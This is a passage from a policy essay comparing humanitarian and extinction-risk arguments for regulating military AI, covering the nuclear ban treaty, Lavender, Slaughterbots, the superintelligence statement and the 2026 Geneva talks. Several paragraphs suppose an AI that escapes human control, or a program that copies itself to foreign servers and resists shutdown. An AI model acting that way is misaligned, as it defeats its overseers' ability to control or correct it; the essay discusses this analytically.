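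However, a change of procedure could explain much of this. Both appeals were old by 2013. The new element was a conference that would vote on a complete ban without waiting for the nuclear-armed states. The campaigners had seen a similar method work for landmines and cluster munitions. The shared danger helped justify using it for nuclear weapons, but there is no way to tell whether testimony alone would have been enough.

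Supporters also hope that the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable, and therefore eventually harder to keep. The Mexican chair at Nayarit argued that states had eliminated weapons in the past after outlawing them. The Norwegian Nobel Committee described a related change when it awarded the 2024 Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo. It said survivors' testimony had helped create a taboo against using nuclear weapons, which no state had used in war for almost 80 years.

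The taboo may well be real, but it began long before the treaty. Defenders of nuclear weapons instead credit those 80 years to deterrence, the expectation that attacking a nuclear-armed state will bring a nuclear attack in return. The taboo and deterrence could both have contributed, and the prize is not independent evidence of how much each did.

### The case that it changed no arsenal

No state has given up a nuclear weapon because of the treaty. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, told the Review Conference that he expected the number to grow. Costa Rica's delegate put the figure at 15,000 in 2017, but the fall since then is mainly due to the United States and Russia dismantling old warheads. New START, the last agreement limiting the two countries' long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the NPT's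 own review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, mainly because of differences over Iran, as Jiji Press' *Hidankyo Regrets as Nuke Nonproliferation Talks Fail* (2026) reported.

The treaty did not cause these failures, but they make it hard to argue that the combined appeal has changed the policies of nuclear-armed states. The cluster munition ban, by contrast, brought in some governments with large stockpiles, including Britain and Germany. The comparison is not entirely fair to the nuclear campaign, because governments value nuclear weapons far more than cluster bombs and would probably have resisted any appeal.

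Some of these governments had accepted the campaign's claims about the harm. In *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference*, le Jeune d'Allegeershecque (2014) told delegates that many had argued "with great force" that using nuclear weapons could have devastating humanitarian consequences, and that Britain agreed. Earlier that year, Australia's foreign minister had cited both the "countless studies" of a large nuclear war and the stories of those who suffered in Japan, in *The humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons* (Australian Foreign Minister, 2014). Britain still kept its weapons, and Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, stayed away from the 2017 negotiations.

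These governments disagreed with the campaign about deterrence. Someone who believes in deterrence can treat Thurlow's memories and the famine model as reasons no one will dare to start a nuclear war. Thurlow called deterrence "utter insanity, illusion and delusion". Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African president of the Review Conference, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep the weapons for ever and never use them, even by accident. His argument is good, but it is about how likely a nuclear war is, and evidence of how terrible the war would be, for one family or the whole world, does not settle that.

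Victims have made some progress with a nuclear-armed state on the separate issue of compensation. During the Review Conference, ICAN reported that the French National Assembly had voted to expand support for people affected by French nuclear tests in Algeria and French Polynesia. France has not joined the treaty, and compensating test victims does not require it to give up any warheads.

### How far the case applies to AI

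Campaigners against nuclear weapons could rely on documented deaths. Nobody seriously disputed what had killed people in Hiroshima, and Thurlow could name relatives who were killed there. Deaths in Gaza are much harder to attribute to software.

The hibakusha could also speak about both dangers because both came from the same kind of weapon. A hydrogen bomb is far more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but both kill by blast, heat and radiation. Most warnings that AI could cause extinction are about future systems that might escape human control, while Lavender produced lists for officers who intended to bomb the people on them. A survivor of one of those strikes could describe what AI-assisted targeting does to a family but would have no special insight into whether a future machine might kill everyone. A campaign on military AI that used both appeals would have to connect arguments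 about different technologies, which the nuclear campaign did not need to do.

Scientists also knew roughly how a nuclear war could cause mass death. Those who disagree about the soot can study large wildfires and volcanic eruptions, and can change one figure in the model to see how the predicted harvests change. People who fear extinction from AI have proposed several ways it might happen, but they have no comparable chain of measured steps. This makes the danger harder to demonstrate to a sceptical government, but it does not show that the danger is small.

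The gap is much narrower when armies connect AI to nuclear weapons. Countries and organisations at the Review Conference raised concerns about AI in nuclear command and control, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, and Austria, Mexico and ICAN held an event on the subject. If software mistook a harmless signal for an incoming missile and a government launched its own in response, people would die from effects that survivors have described and scientists have studied since 1945.

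## The reply that a danger to everyone widens the coalition

People who warn of extinction can admit that a warning on behalf of humanity leaves out the family in Gaza. They can still answer the charge of erasure by claiming that it helps such families, because it brings in allies who would not have acted for their sake. This universal-stakes reply has three premises:

1. People and governments act sooner on a danger to themselves than on one that falls on others.
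2. A danger to everyone gives powerful states and distant publics that kind of reason to act.
3. Allies who join for this reason will also support limits that protect people already targeted.

The first two premises explain why a coalition would grow. Only the third gives the family a reason to welcome its growth.

### Self-interest and the military powers

The ozone layer illustrates the first premise. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals responsible. Ozone loss lets in more of the radiation that causes skin cancer, and light-skinned people in rich countries are especially prone to it. The United States pressed for firm limits. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so fear was not the only reason governments agreed so quickly.

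The premise describes a tendency at most. Norway, Ireland and New Zealand hosted conferences that led to the cluster munition ban, although they had little reason to expect such bombs to fall on their own towns. People also need to feel that a danger to themselves is close before they act on it. The Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought extinction possible but gave it a low priority.

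The second premise is harder to defend when applied to governments. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue that rules often follow the perception of an extreme risk, and they cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention. They also draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that it is easier to protect humanity by identifying evils to avoid than goods to pursue. Their biological example is weaker than it looks. Fear may have helped produce the convention, but it did not secure compliance from a suspicious Soviet Union, which joined and secretly went on making biological weapons.

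Fear can also be a reason to arm. Kritski and Almeida themselves observe that being first to "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, now looks like "a matter of survival and deterrence". In an invented example, two rival states face a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both race to build such a system, 8 percent if only one does, and 1 percent if neither does. A government that stops alone reduces the danger by only two percentage points and gives its rival the lead. Many governments would refuse to do that even if they believed the figures. They would gain far more from an agreement to stop together, if each could check on the other. The shared danger gives both states a reason to want that agreement, but little reason to stop first.

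Some leaders reject the warning, and telling a government that a danger is enormous does little if its leader thinks it is made up. Donald Trump has called talk of AI risks a "hoax" and argued that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to International Business Times UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026).

At the Geneva conference of November 2026, governments heard both appeals at once. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk" (*Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The main military powers still resisted, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which drew on reports by Politico and NPR. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States, whose defence department had set up an Autonomous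 Warfare Command the month before, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Britain's position is the most discouraging for campaigners, because it gave way on cluster munitions in 2008.

### The researchers' letter of 2015

The evidence for the universal-stakes reply is stronger among people outside government. On 28 July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, AI researchers released an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. The campaign, which had previously relied on humanitarian groups and a few academics, now had the support of people who might otherwise have built the weapons, including Demis Hassabis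 and 21 of his colleagues at Google DeepMind (Stop Killer Robots, *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban*, 2015).

The open letter's signatories feared an arms race that would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They expected such people to use the weapons for assassinations, for subduing populations and for "selectively killing a particular ethnic group". They did not mention extinction. The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* (2015), an article presenting the letter, refers to an effect on "the whole of mankind", but most of the letter's own examples are of attacks on particular groups.

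Self-interest did play a part, though not quite in the form described in the first premise. The signatories worried that AI weapons would tarnish their field and cause a public backlash against it, a professional danger much nearer than human extinction. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

The support of powerful signatories did not always last. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and Hassabis was one of two executives who announced the new policy. He did not break with the letter by doing so, since a company can supply AI for weapons that a person still controls. But if a campaign recruits people because they could build a weapon, it has to expect their companies to have commercial reasons for building it.

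### "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of palm-sized drones find people by facial recognition and kill them with small explosive charges. Campaigners timed the release for the first meeting of the Geneva expert group. According to Callender (2017), in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, the dead include American senators, student protesters and hundreds of other civilians. By choosing such victims, the filmmakers applied the first premise directly, because a viewer in Boston who had never worried about a drone strike in Yemen could imagine an attack on a lecture hall.

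The film supports a ban on autonomous weapons. The danger it shows is mass murder by whoever controls the drones, and humanity survives. At the end, the AI researcher Stuart Russell even says that AI could be of enormous benefit, including in defence.

Thomas Callender, then a defence researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, used the same danger to argue against a ban. He wrote that terrorists and rogue states would build such drones whatever law-abiding countries agreed, so a ban would only deprive those countries of a defence. The 2015 signatories thought instead that the weapons would reach terrorists through the black market because armies had mass-produced them, in which case stopping the armies would help. Both routes are possible. Soldiers in Ukraine have turned cheap civilian drones into weapons, which gives Callender some support, but armed groups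 might still struggle to make reliable autonomous ones without military suppliers.

Callender's other arguments are weaker. He thought the film's drones respected the legal principle of distinction because they hit only the people their controllers had chosen. But by his own definition, distinction means telling military targets from civilian ones, and the drones' targets included students and senators, who are civilians. He also thought the United States was already setting a good example, since its policy required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon apparently removed that requirement in an AI memo of January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). A treaty would have made the requirement harder to drop.

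### From Steve Bannon to a papal adviser

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, attracted a much more varied group. Its signatories ask for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

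The list of reasons given includes economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security, and ends with extinction. Signatories could sign for whichever reason mattered to them. The political range of the signatories is therefore good evidence that a danger to everyone can unite opponents, but much weaker evidence that extinction was the danger that united them.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence warning of 2023 but did not sign the new statement. The warning required them only to agree that the risk of extinction deserved priority, while the new statement called for a halt to work their own companies were pursuing. A broad coalition behind a warning may shrink once it makes a demand, and campaigners for a weapons treaty need allies who will support the demand too.

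The signatories asked for nothing about weapons, which is the more immediate difficulty for people already under attack. Lavender can list a man's name without superintelligence, so a worldwide ban on superintelligence would not stop its use.

### Leo XIV's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, on 25 May 2026. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of papal teaching, and this one was addressed to a church of 1.4 billion people. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Leo as writing that lethal decisions must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". AFP's *Pope Leo denounces AI arms race, declares ‘just war’ theory outdated* (2026) reports that he also called for AI to be "disarmed", by which he meant freeing it from a mentality of armed competition and "preventing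 it from dominating humanity".

The Los Angeles Times reported that the pope and humanitarian groups had framed autonomous weapons as an "existential debate". "Existential" fits the pope's tone better than his reasons, which concern moral responsibility, war and exploitation rather than human extinction. He did fear a loss of control, and said at the launch that some autonomous weapons were "practically beyond any human reach to govern them", as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026).

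Leo also wrote about people whom AI already harms. He described content moderators who have to watch disturbing material and children who dig up rare earth elements as "scarred, injured and worn down" so that the computing can continue. He is an exception to the criticism that speaking for all humanity hides particular victims, perhaps because his argument starts from the dignity of each person rather than the survival of the species.

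His requests became more specific as the Geneva conference approached. According to UNN's *Machines are tools* (2026), he used an address on 30 October to ask states to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" and to call for remedies for people harmed by AI. In its paper to the conference, the Holy See asked for a binding agreement and, until then, a moratorium on developing the weapons. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* quotes the paper's complaint that AI makes war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data", which is very close to what Stop Killer Robots means by digital dehumanisation.

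An appeal to all humanity can still divide its audience. The encyclical also declared "just war" theory outdated while Trump's officials were using it to defend the war in Iran. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, was among them. An American official who might have accepted limits on autonomous weapons would have found them in a document that condemned his government's war.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

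Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended the encyclical's launch and said companies like his needed outside scrutiny. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the American military. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of American citizens. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected these limits, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Human Rights Watch reported that he quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products.

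This dispute comes closer than any of the public appeals to testing the third premise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both signed the 2023 extinction statement. When the Pentagon asked their companies to accept its terms, Anthropic refused and suffered considerably for it, while OpenAI took the contract. A stated concern about extinction evidently did not determine how either company would treat military limits. It may have influenced Anthropic's decision, but in Human Rights Watch's account the dispute was over what "responsible AI" means in war, and nobody on either side gave extinction as the reason.

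Human Rights Watch sided with the company for its own reasons, repeating its long-standing warnings about civilian deaths, accountability and bias. A humanitarian organisation and an AI company supported the same limit without having to agree on why it was needed. Defenders of the universal-stakes reply hope for this kind of alliance, although it did not change the Pentagon's decision.

### Whom the new allies' limits would protect

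The third premise is logically weak. A person who joins a campaign because of a danger to everyone has a reason to support limits that reduce that danger, but not necessarily other limits. Anthony Aguirre, for example, centered his 2020 case for a treaty on catastrophic risk and set aside software that recommends targets to people. The table applies the same question to each appeal, using the case of an officer who approves an air strike on a man whom Lavender has listed.

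| Appeal | Was extinction a stated reason? | Would the requested limit restrict the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' letter, 2015 | No | No, because an officer approves it |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | No | No, for the same reason |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Yes, as one of several | No, because Lavender is not superintelligent |
| Anthropic's limits, 2026 | No | No, because the weapon is not fully autonomous |
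| Leo XIV, 2026 | No | Probably, if the officer's approval is a formality |

Anthropic's limit on surveillance is just as narrow. As Human Rights Watch describes it, the limit protects American citizens, so it would not protect a foreigner whose messages help put him on a target list.

The table is a hard test, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict the strike either, even if survivors had written it. The researchers' ban would do more for a cyclist in Ukraine whom a drone's software targeted by mistake, if the drone counted as autonomous. Still, only Leo's demand would clearly extend beyond autonomous weapons to a person who approves killings without thinking about them, and he argued from human dignity.

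Defenders have a better version of the premise, which is that allies need not care about present victims if they will sign a treaty that protects those victims. A treaty in force binds every member, whatever its motive for joining. For example, states that joined the nuclear ban out of fear for the planet still owe assistance to victims of nuclear testing. This answer works if someone insists on including protections for victims and the other allies do not remove them.

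The Future of Life Institute is the best example of an ally that now speaks up for victims. After the Geneva conference, its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors". He took the weapon's name from his organisation's fictional film and spoke as if the weapon now existed. His claim goes further than the evidence, since activists report only some use of drones that strike independently. But he did not mention extinction, and he urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard".

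Beatrice Fihn, who came to the same conference, has a background in humanitarian disarmament. She led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 and later founded Lex International, which campaigns on international law. According to the Los Angeles Times, she told the Associated Press that the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". She criticized the delay, while Tegmark, who is better known for warning about extinction, spoke of dead civilians. One quoted remark doesn't establish how Fihn would argue at length, but the two evidently wanted much the same thing from Geneva.

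Their agreement only partly supports the third premise. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute had also co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC and the UN human rights office, where ministers called for treaty negotiations. An organisation concerned with extinction can clearly work with humanitarian ones. But if the premise is right, people who did not care about autonomous weapons will start to care after joining for another reason. Tegmark is not an example of this, because he signed the 2015 letter and his institute has opposed such weapons ever since.

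### Governments of the South that speak for everyone

Governments of the Global South, like researchers and popes, have used universal language. Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African states followed with a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. All three groups argued in terms that any government could adopt, such as international security, the laws of war and human control over force, and none based its case on human extinction.

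These declarations count against a simple version of the charge of erasure, in which the North speaks for humanity and the South can speak only as a victim. Few of the governments involved could point to citizens killed by an autonomous weapon. By presenting the issue as a matter of common security, they claimed a right to help write the rules before that happened. Kritski and Almeida, who work on AI at institutions in Brazil and the United States, similarly write about "extreme global harms" and add that their concern is "not about the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity".

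Small island states have long presented climate change as a danger both to themselves and to everyone. At climate talks they campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", because warming of more than 1.5°C could make some low-lying islands uninhabitable. They also warned larger countries that the same rising seas and storms would affect them later. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, a goal that many richer countries had resisted.

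The islanders had less success with the harm they were already suffering. The agreement recognises "loss and damage" from climate change, but governments stated in the accompanying decision that this gave no basis for liability or compensation. They took seven more years to agree to set up a fund. The islands had won allies by appealing to a shared danger, and those allies accepted a common target much sooner than a duty to pay particular victims. A coalition on military AI could divide at the same point. The United States or Britain might one day accept a rule against runaway escalation but not a duty to compensate a bombed family.

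### When alarm backfires

A larger coalition does not necessarily produce a ban. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, studied why Stop Killer Robots had failed to win one in its first decade, even though it had united almost 200 organisations and gained the support of thousands of experts and more than twenty Nobel Peace laureates. They call the problem over-securitization. To securitize an issue is to present it as a threat serious enough to require urgent measures. In their view, the campaign did this by bringing in more and more supporters and by deepening people's sense of insecurity with images from science fiction.

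Their explanation begins with the weapons. A landmine is one kind of object, but military systems vary in how much of an attack they carry out alone and in whether they follow preset rules or learn and adapt. A Patriot missile battery can fire without a human order, but it follows preset rules and defends against incoming missiles. Solovyeva and Hynek reserve "autonomous weapons" for systems that can select and attack human targets by themselves and adapt as they do so. They argue that the term "killer robots" blurs these distinctions, and that audiences who think of *The Terminator* get a distorted idea of the weapons. Opponents can then dismiss the campaign without answering its arguments.

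Callender's article, for example, opens by describing *Slaughterbots* and asking whether it was the trailer for a new science fiction blockbuster. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the other side, has the same weakness. It describes Lavender and drones in Ukraine and later asks whether humanity could be "on the brink", without explaining how target lists would lead there. A sceptical official could reject the idea that humanity is at risk and feel excused from considering Lavender and the drones.

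Solovyeva and Hynek studied a single campaign, so they cannot tell how it would have done with a calmer message. They contrast it with the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, which they say each took much less than a decade, but the laser ban took nine years from the Swedish and Swiss proposal of 1986. Military powers also have a simpler reason to refuse a ban on autonomous weapons. They want to use the weapons, and the consensus rule lets them block a ban. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest a more technical debate aimed at the lowest common denominator. Governments in Geneva have already held expert talks for more than a decade under the consensus rule, which favours that kind of agreement, and they still have not agreed that the outcome should be binding.

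Allies may also change what a campaign works on. The Future of Life Institute describes itself as the world's largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff, and in 2021 it received a gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Humanity & Inclusion, by contrast, could no longer bring survivors to conferences as it wanted after its funding was cut. If the richer partner pays for the films, forums and travel, it can easily end up deciding which dangers the coalition talks about, even if everyone means well.

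There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Humanitarian groups chose to focus on autonomous weapons in 2012, before the Future of Life Institute existed, so nobody can blame the institute if a treaty leaves out Lavender. The difficulty would come in later bargaining. Suppose the United States offered to accept limits on weapons that could escalate a war, on condition that software for listing targets stayed unregulated. Someone who had joined to prevent a catastrophe might reasonably take the offer, but the relatives of people killed from such lists would have good reason to refuse it. The coalition would need to have decided beforehand whether to let them.

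## What each approach asks a treaty to do

If humanitarian groups and people worried about extinction formed a coalition, they would eventually have to agree on a treaty text, but their published demands differ in almost every clause. The humanitarian groups want rules about weapons that attack people, while those worried about extinction mostly want rules about advanced AI, whether or not it is part of a weapon, or about decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

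Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC have set out what a weapons treaty should contain. The seven governments that made a proposal before the November 2026 conference instead asked for formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press. This would commit states to negotiate binding rules without settling which weapons to ban.

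On the extinction side, three texts make specific demands. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists, Nobel laureates and former political leaders launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should allow. The Statement on Superintelligence, published a month later, asks for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The third is the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on human control over nuclear command. None of them is purely about extinction. The red lines call does not use the word, and the dangers it lists range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment.

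| | Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC | Red lines call and Statement on Superintelligence | Resolution on nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves | Advanced AI, civilian or military | Command systems for nuclear weapons |
| Test for prohibition | The weapon targets people, or humans cannot adequately control or predict it | The system or use is too dangerous for anyone to allow | A machine could take over the launch decision |
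| Duties to people already harmed | Not among the main demands | None | None |
| Who takes part | States, with humanitarian groups present | Governments; scientists and the public must agree before any halt ends | States, above all the nine with nuclear weapons |
| What counts as success | A binding treaty, even without some military powers | Limits that every leading developer obeys | Nuclear-armed states that keep humans in control |

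### A ban on targeting people

Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, proposes a treaty with three main obligations. The first is a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The second is to adopt the campaign's bans on autonomous weapons that lack such control or that target people. The third is to regulate all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. The treaty would presumably allow the Phalanx, an American gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship, to stay in service. The treaty would also apply to police forces in peacetime.

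The ban on targeting people goes further than the demand for human control. Suppose an officer understands a drone thoroughly, confines it to one field for ten minutes and knows that only enemy soldiers are there. The officer arguably has meaningful control, and the laws of war allow attacks on enemy soldiers. Stop Killer Robots would still ban the drone, because it finds the soldiers by matching them to a profile.

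The ICRC wants a similar ban. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, it also asked states to restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC 2026). Such a weapon could attack a tank, which is a military objective by nature, but not a school, which becomes one only through its use, for instance if soldiers fire from its windows. Attacking the tank would still kill its crew, so the rule protects a soldier on foot better than one inside a vehicle. That makes sense if the objection is to reducing a person to a profile, but less sense if the only aim is to save lives.

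### What the Geneva experts agreed

The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), did not go that far. It would have prohibited autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and the use of any autonomous weapon against civilians or with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Much the same rules already apply to every weapon. The draft came closest to the ICRC's position in a list of measures that states "should" take, which included limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to military objects.

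The draft also included a provision against manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that a state could not use lawfully, with an exception for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, traced this exception to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). In September he removed the paragraph on manufacturing. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

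Delegates also cut ethical considerations from the final text, along with any reference to traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system reached its result. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The text also covers only the laws of war, although the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons too. Leaving out human rights law matters most for policing, where the laws of war usually do not apply.

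The definition of the weapons is fairly broad. In another United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. It includes a weapon that picks its own targets from a class, such as armoured vehicles in a certain area, but apparently not one sent against a particular formation that officers have already identified.

On 1 September Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch (2026), urged delegates to adopt the draft or a stronger text, and warned that anything less would undo their progress. The delegates adopted a weaker text, and Human Rights Watch still called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The endorsement was probably sensible, because a record 76 states supported negotiations by then and needed a text to start from. But it also gave the governments that had insisted on the cuts little reason to expect a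 penalty for demanding further cuts.

### Red lines and launch decisions

The organisers of the red lines call left the final list to governments but suggested examples. Some would suit a humanitarian campaign, such as bans on mass surveillance and on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability. Others concern AI that copies itself without permission or that people cannot shut down. The call therefore comes closest to a joint programme for the two sides. But it leaves out the humanitarian ban on targeting people as such, so the officer with the drone over the field might meet its requirements for human control and accountability.

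The organisers also suggested a ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of these decisions, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in November 2024. Yet six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the General Assembly's non-binding resolution on the issue.

Human control over a nuclear launch can also become a formality, just as an officer's approval of an air strike can. Suppose software reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president makes the decision, as the rule requires, but the software has supplied almost all the information behind it. To prevent a mistaken launch, a treaty would have to cover warning systems as well as the final order. The 2022 promise partly does this, because it covers actions that inform the decision.

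### A drone, a runaway program and a target list

Cheap drones that target people by their body heat are among the first weapons that Stop Killer Robots would ban. The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A halt to superintelligence would not affect these drones, and someone who worries only about extinction has little reason to prioritise them, because even thousands would not endanger humanity.

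Suppose a commercial program that manages computer networks copies itself to servers abroad and resists every attempt to shut it down. People who fear extinction would see this as close to the central danger. A campaigner for victims of war might not consider it a disarmament matter, because the program is not a weapon and has not attacked anyone. The Geneva elements would not apply to it either.

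Neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a halt to superintelligence would restrict Lavender. The suggested red line against mass surveillance might, if it stopped armies from collecting the personal data used to make target lists. Oddly, a text inspired partly by fear of runaway AI would then protect the family in Gaza more than a ban on autonomous weapons would. But governments have not adopted that red line, and armies would ask for an exemption.

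### Help for people already harmed

The expert group's December 2025 draft contains nothing on victim assistance. The chair also didn't mention it when he listed the contents of the adopted elements as the definition of the weapons, the laws of war, human control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

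Surprisingly, victim assistance is not one of the three main obligations that Human Rights Watch proposes, though the organisation argues that victims have a right to remedy, including reparations. A CCW protocol can include such assistance, as the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war already requires members to help victims if they are in a position to do so.

*The value of ‘victim assistance’ in international agreements on civilian protection*, a 2019 discussion paper from the British campaign group Article 36, makes the general case for victim assistance. Bans are meant to prevent future victims, but people already harmed still have rights and needs. The paper recommends that later weapons agreements build on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and that governments involve victims as a first step. It accepts that different weapons may call for different kinds of help, and acknowledges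 "concerns and resistance" to such duties.

A mine can injure people for decades after a war, while a drone that has exploded leaves little to clear. This is a reason to leave clearance out of a treaty, but not victim assistance, because someone who loses a leg to a drone needs the same care as someone who loses it to a mine. Cost is a more serious objection to requiring assistance. Under the model of the cluster munition treaty, Ukraine would be responsible for assisting people injured by Russian drones on territory it controls, and richer members would have considerable freedom to decline to help.

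Victims would also find it hard to prove what the software did. If a treaty promised help only to people injured by an autonomous weapon, the cyclist in Ukraine would probably get nothing, because she would have to show that the drone's software had chosen her. Delegates in Geneva removed the reference to traceability that might have helped her prove it.

A duty based on need would avoid this. The treaty could promise medical and financial help to everyone injured by an armed drone, whoever or whatever selected the target, and a hospital record would be enough to support a claim. The Convention on Cluster Munitions already takes a step in this direction by forbidding governments to favour cluster munition victims over people injured by other causes. A sceptic could fairly reply that such a clause has little to do with autonomy and amounts to a promise to the war-wounded in general, and some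 governments might refuse it for that reason. It would still be better for the cyclist than a narrower promise of help that she could never claim.

Compensation is harder, because the state that pays has to be responsible for the harm. Negotiators could put the burden of proof on the army. If it used drones able to choose their own targets, it would have to pay unless it released records showing that a human had chosen the injured person as a target. Armies would resist revealing how their weapons work, and the duty would not bind states outside the treaty. The December draft included only "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate possible violations, and had no provision for telling the victim the result.

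### Who has to join

Human Rights Watch wants states to negotiate in a forum that decides by vote, sets clear deadlines and includes civil society. Such a forum suits the humanitarian aim because a weapons treaty can do some good even if some military powers do not join. Each army that gives up a weapon spares the people it would have attacked with that weapon.

A halt to superintelligence depends much more on who stays out. If such a system could kill everyone, one company in a country outside the agreement could be enough to cause the disaster. Supporters of a halt therefore need the United States and China more than they need the other governments that voted for talks on autonomous weapons. A majority vote without the great powers may be progress for Stop Killer Robots but nearly useless to supporters of a halt. A rule on nuclear launch decisions needs fewer governments, since only nine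 could break it, and an agreement between two of them would reduce the danger.

None of these arrangements guarantees a hearing for people under attack. The superintelligence statement makes strong public support a condition for ending the halt, which gives them no more say than anyone else. In Geneva, civil society groups could take part in the expert group's work, but on the first day of its last session Stop Killer Robots held a side event called "Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed", according to UNODA.

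Supporters of a weapons treaty also disagree about how much to settle for. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, the deadline the red lines call also set. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that a "ban or bust" debate hides other useful results. Blanchard reports that some policymakers value political declarations and legal guidance as steps towards later rules.

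He has a point about weapons, because guidance that led some armies to test their drones properly could save lives. But some governments do not want any later rules. In September, Russia told delegates that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to keep control. Türkiye accepted the expert group's elements but insisted that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Austria wants to base a protocol on the same elements.
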